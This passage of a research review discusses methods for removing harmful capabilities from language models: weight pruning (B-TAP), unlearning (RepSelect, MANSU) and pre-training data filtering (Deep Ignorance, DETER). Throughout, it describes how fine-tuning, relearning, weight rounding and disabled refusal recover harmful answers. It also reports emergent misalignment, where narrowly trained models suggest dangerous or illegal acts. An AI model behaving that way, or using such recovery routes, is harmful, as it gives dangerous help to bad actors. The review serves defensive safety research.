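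The researchers also argue that the mechanisms are separate because the weights for the four abilities hardly overlap, but this is weak evidence. For any two abilities, the shared weights made up less than 3.3% of the combined set. However, the researchers' two methods for removing refusal chose sets with an overlap of only 0.02% in Llama, yet had similar effects on behaviour. If two nearly separate sets of weights can control the same ability, a lack of overlap doesn't show that two abilities are distinct.

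Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, where they tried to keep models honest when instructed to lie. Their method scores each weight by its size and by how much more active its input is under instructions to lie than under instructions to be truthful, then rescales the top 4%. They compared this with choosing the weights that rank high for lying but not for truthfulness, which resembles B-TAP's third step. The two sets of weights overlapped by at most 4%, yet both methods worked. The average share of honest answers over five models rose from 63.0% to 84.9% with the first method and 76.6% with the second. B-TAP's weights are therefore probably one of several effective sets, and the changes in behaviour are better evidence of separate mechanisms than the lists of weights are.

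### Does the knowledge survive?

A model could recognize that a request for malware is dangerous, and explain why, without knowing how to write any. The tests of detection and explanation therefore don't show that the detailed knowledge survived pruning.

Fine-tuning is a better test. After the researchers trained the pruned models on 30 harmful requests and answers, the models largely went back to giving harmful answers to other requests. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model all the information needed to answer new requests about malware, privacy and physical harm, so much of that information must have survived pruning. Interpreted as a relearning test, this result suggests that pruning damaged the models' ability to produce harmful answers more than the knowledge behind them.

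The recovery was only partial, and probably smaller than the StrongREJECT scores indicate. Some answers had the form of a harmful answer but no usable content. When asked to develop a tool for faking business reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a detailed specification after fine-tuning, which scored 0.95. The pruned one only named the tool and described it in one sentence, but still scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide instead, yet got a higher harmfulness score than the unpruned model, which had complied.

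The researchers therefore had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. For the unpruned models, the median score after fine-tuning was 9. The pruned models gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4.

The answers may have been empty because pruning damaged the production mechanism, so that the model knew the details but could not put them into an answer. Or pruning may have destroyed some of the details as well. The general benchmarks can't settle this, because they cover trivia, academic subjects, mathematics and code but have no dedicated test of hazardous knowledge. Giving the models WMDP's multiple-choice questions before and after pruning would help, since a model can pick the right option without writing out a harmful answer.

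Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also weakened the protection from pruning, most of all in the largest model. The pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 0.01 on plain harmful requests before fine-tuning on a general-purpose dataset and 0.15 afterward. An unpruned model with the same fine-tuning scored 0.22. The dataset was not meant to teach harmful answers, so the pruned model probably still had much of what it needed to produce them. The pruned Llama model scored only 0.04 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.30 without pruning.

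Pruning therefore doesn't fully remove harmful answers, but it does more than add a refusal, because harmful answers stay rarer even when the refusal is gone.

The researchers also tried to prune factual knowledge, using the same method to find the weights behind answers to 1,000 trivia questions. As they removed more of these weights, factual accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers declined together, roughly in proportion. This shows that B-TAP can't separate some abilities from the rest. It also suggests that facts as a whole are harder to cut out than compliance. But the experiment concerned general knowledge, so it doesn't rule out removing a narrow body of hazardous facts.

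### Learning a bad habit without spreading it

The researchers also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may suggest dangerous or illegal activities to someone who only says they are bored.

They used three sets of 6,000 examples, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They first fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from a set and had it answer the other 1,000 prompts. They then used those answers to find weights to prune in the original model, and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. The pruned model learned the narrow behaviour as well as an unpruned one did, but it misbehaved much less on unrelated questions. Pruning weights found with one set often also reduced the misbehaviour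 on unrelated questions caused by fine-tuning on another.

Pruning the weights for harmful answers had a much smaller and less consistent effect. Complying with harmful requests and generalising from bad examples therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

### Separability grows during training

The researchers then compared base models with versions that had received further training. They supplied the opening of a harmful answer and measured how much pruning could reduce harmfulness without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was 57% in the base model and 95% in the instruction-trained version. For Mistral-7B, the reductions were 18% and 90%.

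The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions of 95% and 97%. But they refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of cases before pruning. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pre-training text included examples of safe behaviour.

OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a more detailed view because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the model's scores on the developers' own safety tests, which are in the last column of the table.

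| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction, opening supplied | Reduction, refusal also disabled | Safety score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 47.1% | – | – |
| After mid-training | 54.7% | – | – |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 89.5 |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% | 89.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 87.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the benefit of pruning disappears when refusal is disabled, so pruning had mainly strengthened the refusal. From the DPO stage on, pruning also damages the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral's instruction-trained model, which had no explicit safety training, resembles the supervised fine-tuning stage, and pruning reduces its harmful output by only 39.7% when refusal is disabled.

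The researchers propose that safety training first installs a refusal gate, and that further training then concentrates the critical parts of producing harmful answers in a small set of weights. They write that the change may come from DPO specifically or from something else.

Most of OLMo's DPO data had a broader purpose than training the model to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones, which is how the researchers describe DPO. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model the rejected one in 125,000 of the pairs. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged which answers were better. The model had also seen safety data before DPO, during supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 examples from one safety dataset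 in supervised fine-tuning and 2,203 in DPO.

The model's general abilities also improved during DPO. Its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 51.0 to 69.3, while its safety score barely moved. Separability also increases with model size. Among instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, the researchers could not separate harmful production from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so with noticeable damage to ordinary ability at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion. The jump in OLMo's separability could therefore come partly from the model becoming more capable. Training the same checkpoint with and without the safety pairs would help distinguish the effect of safety training from that of greater capability.

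### Is safety training only a gate?

Earlier evidence showed that safety training acts mostly on the start of an answer and that DPO bypasses toxic value vectors without erasing them. The pruning results suggest that training can also change more than the refusal itself. If OLMo's later training had only adjusted the refusal mechanism, pruning should have worked about equally well before and after DPO once that mechanism was disabled.

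DPO made harmful production easier to cut out of the OLMo model but did not weaken it. With refusal disabled and the opening supplied, the unpruned model scored 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after DPO. Until someone removes the weights behind harmful production, the model still depends on refusal to avoid giving harmful answers.

An edit can make a base model refuse more often, as DINM did in Mistral, but removing its ability to produce harmful answers is harder. Even when the researchers allowed trivia accuracy to fall by 20 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 57% in the base version of Llama, 61% in OLMo's and 35% in Mistral's. For these models, it would make more sense to do safety training first and prune afterwards.

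This may be a limit of the method rather than of base models. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers had to start the base models' harmful answers with ten tokens from the instruction-trained version. Another way of collecting answers or scoring weights might find a better set to prune.

The results also leave open how harmful answers arise in an intact model. Pruning shows that the chosen weights are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour, but not that they are sufficient. They work together with the rest of the network, including the weights that hold general knowledge. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. The researchers present their results as insight into the mechanism, not as a ready-to-use defence.

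## Do stronger unlearning or changes to pre-training achieve removal?

In most of the tests, a little retraining or rounding the model's weights brought unlearned material back. Newer unlearning methods hold up much better, but their results don't show that the altered model contains no more of the material than one never trained on it. Filtering the pre-training text comes closer to that standard, because a model can't memorise documents left out of its training. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and it can learn the material later.

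### Changing the directions that relearning leaves alone

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that unlearning is easy to undo because it changes the same directions in the model's internal state as relearning does. They looked for the directions in which the state varies most while a model processes hazardous biology text. In Llama models, the strongest directions correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" or common words such as "the", while weaker ones respond to narrow technical facts.

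They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous text for 50 steps. The 50 strongest directions accounted for 34% of the weight change within the directions they analysed. The share was 33–41% for older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

The evidence that the strong directions are not specific to hazardous text is weaker. The ten strongest account for 19.3% of the variation on hazardous text and 4.5% on ordinary biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For the weakest group, the ratio is only 1.4. The strong directions are therefore more specific to hazardous text in relative terms, although the paper presents the falling ratio as evidence of the opposite. Changing them should still do more collateral damage, because they account for far more of the variation on ordinary biology text per direction than the weak ones do.

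RepSelect has four steps:

1. Train a small LoRA add-on on the unwanted material, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly.
2. With the add-on active, calculate the gradient G for making this material less likely, for each feed-forward weight matrix.
3. Split G into separate patterns and weaken the 512 strongest.
4. Discard the add-on and change the weights once, using what is left of G.

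The third step uses singular value decomposition, which splits G into a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on. RepSelect multiplies each of the 512 largest strengths by (σ_min/σᵢ)², where σ_min is the smallest of the 512. If there were only three patterns, with strengths of 10, 2 and 1, their new strengths would be 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the strongest pattern would become the weakest.

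For the relearning test, the researchers unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on half of them for ten passes, and tested it on the other half. They stopped every unlearning method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a fixed small amount, so no method could score well by damaging the model. The table shows the average probability per token that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answers on WMDP's biology questions.

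| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Retrained on half of the facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Retrained on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

After retraining on half of the facts, the RepSelect model scored 13 points below the original, while the NPO model scored only 2 points below. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's gap from the original was 4 to 40 times as large as the gap for the best of five older methods. General knowledge barely declined, with Llama's MMLU accuracy falling from 64.0% to 63.8%. An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and restricted retraining to the directions it changes recovered less than one who used ordinary fine-tuning.

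These comparisons are with the original model and other unlearning methods, not with a model that never learned the facts. This matters because a model may assign a low probability to an answer it knows but avoids. In another test, Sondej and colleagues put five examples with answers in the prompt. Llama scored 0.001 after RepSelect and 0.517 before it. The paper calls this score accuracy in one place and a probability per token in another. If it is accuracy on four-option questions, guessing would score 0.25. If it is a probability, a fluent model that had never learned the fact would probably still give the right words a probability above 0.001. Either way, the model seems to avoid the right answer.

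RepSelect also worked less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Unlearning lowered the per-token probability of Llama's harmful answers about animal abuse from 0.156 to 0.128, but fine-tuning then raised it to 0.178, higher than in the untouched model. The same fine-tuning also makes the untouched model worse, and the paper puts the remaining reduction at 13% per token. It calculates that a 50-token answer would therefore keep only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. That is correct for one exact wording, but a model can word an abusive answer in many ways, so the chance that it gives some abusive answer may fall much less.

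### Unlearning that survives 4-bit rounding

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compared the weight changes from unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the gaps between the 4-bit values they used. The smallest gap was roughly 0.001, but gradient ascent on the whole model changed a typical weight by only 0.0000012.

Their method, MANSU, concentrates the change in fewer weights and then makes it larger:

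1. Compare prompts containing the right answer with prompts containing a wrong one, and estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference. The five feed-forward layers with the highest totals form the "circuit".
2. Train only these layers to make the hazardous answers less likely, while leaving alone the weights that matter most for ordinary text.
3. Enlarge every change smaller than 0.00084 to that size. A weight that training moved from 0.0100 to 0.0101, for example, ends up at 0.01084.

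The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after rounding, and general accuracy on MMLU before rounding.

| Method | Full precision | 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

With MANSU, rounding lowered accuracy further instead of restoring it. But NPO did almost as well on this model, and 39% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In Qwen-3-8B, MANSU left accuracy at 58.1% after rounding, down from 80.3% in the original model. NPO lowered it to 32.0% but reduced general accuracy far more than MANSU did.

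It isn't clear that the third step protects the unlearning. Without it, Llama's accuracy was 51.3% and still fell slightly after rounding, so there was no recovery to prevent. The description of this step is also hard to reconcile with the training settings. Thirty training steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight by only about 0.00003, so MANSU would have to enlarge nearly every change about 28-fold or more. An appendix instead describes the step as resetting small changes to zero, which would undo almost all of the unlearning.

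Sadhu and colleagues also claim that MANSU erases the knowledge structurally. They repeated the circuit analysis after unlearning and added up how much each connection's contribution had changed. Divided by the original total, this change was 1.14 for MANSU and 0.85 for NPO. A variant of NPO that had ruined the model's general abilities scored 1.43, so a high value can also come from broad damage. The researchers therefore also require that activity outside the circuit change little, and MANSU met this requirement.

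Together, these measurements show that the model no longer uses its old route to the answer in the same way. The paper doesn't test whether the model could quickly relearn the answer. The evidence for RepSelect is better, since its unlearning survived both relearning and 4-bit rounding, even though it wasn't designed to withstand rounding.

### One recipe for knowledge and toxicity?

RepSelect uses the same procedure for facts and for behaviour. Atil and colleagues argue that the two need different objectives, because their objective for dangerous knowledge hardly reduced toxicity. They attribute this to the model representing toxicity differently from layer to layer. When they trained toxicity probes on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A change aimed at one layer's direction can therefore miss much of the toxicity signal in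 the others.

Their toxicity objective therefore targets nine layers at once. With hᵢ for the state at the last token in layer i and wᵢ for that layer's probe direction, it minimises

L = (h₁ · w₁)² + (h₂ · w₂)² + … + (h₉ · w₉)²

on toxic text, plus a penalty for changing the model's state on ordinary text. The sum is zero when every state is at right angles to its layer's toxic direction. Targeting only one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while groups of three or more usually reduced it further.

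The knowledge objective is a variant of RMU that compares the directions of internal states but ignores their lengths. The researchers scored it by multiplying forgetting by retained general ability, after correcting for guessing. It scored higher than two versions of RMU in Mistral, Qwen and Olmo. In Llama it scored 0.00, compared with 0.29 for the unaltered model, almost certainly because general ability had dropped to the level of guessing.

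The same objective may need different settings for different models. The method adjusts the penalty's weight during training, and for toxicity this weight ended at 0.41 in Olmo and 78 in Mistral.

The comparison supports separate objectives in only one direction, because Atil and colleagues did not try the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge. They also did not retrain the models afterwards, so their results show that a tailored objective suppresses toxicity better, but not that it removes more. RepSelect suggests that a shared recipe is possible but needs a step that brings the behaviour out first. Leaving out the LoRA add-on made no difference on WMDP, but it reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on sycophancy, animal abuse and facts about real people.

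A developer who wants to remove both hazardous knowledge and toxic language therefore can't assume that success with one carries over to the other.

### Keeping hazardous text out of pre-training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

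The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which decides whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

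The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strongest filter skips the classifier and removes every document the term list flags, 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in the final part. A weaker version uses the classifier in the final part and removes 4.96% of the documents there.

The researchers also made the test of knowledge stricter. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can beat guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model sees one answer at a time, and the software compares the probabilities the model gives them. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing in this format. They showed no loss on unrelated tests.

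The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The models withstood this better than any model with only post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores either. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal state on harmful text. One would expect both results if circuit breaking only hides the knowledge and the filtered models never had it.

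Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But every defence failed against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

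This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. But anyone who has the weights can supply the documents themselves.

The researchers also had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information, and mixed the results into the last part of pre-training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the rewritten text taught the models cues that help with biology questions in general.

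Filtering the pre-training data meets the standard for removal because the model never sees the harmful material, except what the filter misses. But it requires training a new model and can't remove the material from one that has already learned it.

### Training against the material during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ask in *DETER* whether pre-training can make unwanted knowledge even harder to acquire than filtering does. They use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because small models can learn measurable amounts of it and biology is a closely related subject that the model should retain.

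A classifier ranked the documents in an educational web corpus by medical content. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained on the rest. They kept the most medical part of what they had removed, equal to 5% of the corpus, and used it for gradient ascent at regular intervals. Leaving out the optimiser's adjustments, an ordinary training step is

θ ← θ − η × ∇L(kept text)

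where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the usual loss. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER adds one step in the opposite direction, on medical text:

θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

The constant c was 5 in the three smaller models and 3 in the largest. One extra step in every 50 adds only about 2% to the computation, and the ordinary steps in between repair much of the damage to other abilities.

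To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The table shows how many tokens this took for models with 1.03 billion parameters, and how far each model's loss was above or below the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. Token filtering removes individual medical tokens instead of whole documents.

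| Method | Tokens to recover | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

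DETER required 20.4 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3.1 times at 113 million parameters to 4.1 times at 224 million and 13.5 times at 521 million. RMU damaged medical answers slightly more at the largest size, but that damage was much easier to undo.

DETER does moderate damage to other knowledge. The loss on biology questions was +0.44 with document filtering alone and +0.59 with DETER, and the loss on general questions was +0.03 and +0.16. Starting the gradient ascent later made the models more resistant but did more damage to their knowledge of biology. At 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through pre-training raised the advantage over filtering from 13.5 to 16.0 times, and the loss on biology questions from +0.70 to +1.02.

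Filtering is still an important part of the method. In the smallest model, gradient ascent without filtering also increased resistance, but it reduced general ability much more for the same level of resistance.

The loss before fine-tuning can be misleading. An optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate records for ordinary training and for gradient ascent. When Glarou and Jaggi used a shared record in the smallest model, its loss on PubMed text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which looks like far stronger suppression. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model took no more fine-tuning to recover than with separate records. Sharing the record also raised the model's loss on biology text by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

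Every model in the study eventually matched the unfiltered one. The largest DETER model took 2.09 million tokens to do so, or 0.010% of the pre-training amount, so DETER slows relearning but does not come close to preventing it. The researchers pre-trained each model only once, and no model had more than about one billion parameters. It is still unknown whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to hazardous knowledge.

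Whether DETER achieves removal may depend on how removal is defined. It is harder to teach medicine to a DETER model than to a filtered one, so by the relearning test DETER goes beyond removal. But a filtered model's weights contain no information from the removed documents, whereas a DETER model has trained on some of them, if only to make them less likely. Filtering could therefore meet Deeb and Roger's stricter definition, under which the weights must reveal nothing about the material, even though DETER does not.

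### Why did filtering seem so much weaker in DETER?

Glarou and Jaggi found that a model protected only by document filtering matched the unfiltered model after training on 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology. The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers, which also depends on style and vocabulary.

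A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too little to teach a model medicine. The filtered model must have learned mainly what medical papers look like, or have already picked up much of the medicine from the remaining text. The results on medical questions suggest that recovering knowledge takes longer. DETER models of the two largest sizes still did worse on these questions than filtered ones after fine-tuning on 0.08% of the pre-training amount, well past the point where they matched the unfiltered model on PubMed. By then, however, token filtering had caught up with DETER.

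### What could go wrong with filtering?

At the threshold Glarou and Jaggi used to select text for gradient ascent, 94% of the selected documents were medical, but the classifier found only 51% of all medical documents. The looser threshold they used for filtering catches more. They did not test how much worse the results get with a less accurate classifier. A mistake can do more harm in DETER than in ordinary filtering, because DETER removes a wrongly selected useful document from the ordinary training text and also trains the model against it.

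Some evidence suggests that imperfect labels are tolerable. Glarou and Jaggi cite Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering still works with noisy labels if pre-training is long enough. They also cite *Beyond Data Filtering*, whose method confines what a model learns from hazardous text to particular weights that developers can then delete. This method can outperform filtering when labels are imperfect.

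A model might also infer missing facts from related knowledge. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* partly test this. The filtered models had plenty of general biology to reason from and still scored no better than guessing when they couldn't see the answer options. But these models had only 6.9 billion parameters and had not been trained to reason at length, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. A much stronger model could infer more from the same text, and the results with abstracts in the prompt show that even a small model can use hazardous information once it has it.

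A model with little knowledge of a danger may be worse at recognising it. Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests, but their pre-training data had covered those harms, so that result doesn't carry over to models trained on filtered data. A keyword filter could make the problem worse, because it removes warnings about dangerous pathogens along with technical papers on them. The main tests in *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* measure a model's knowledge and how well it predicts text, so a model could pass them all and still fail to recognise a dangerous request.
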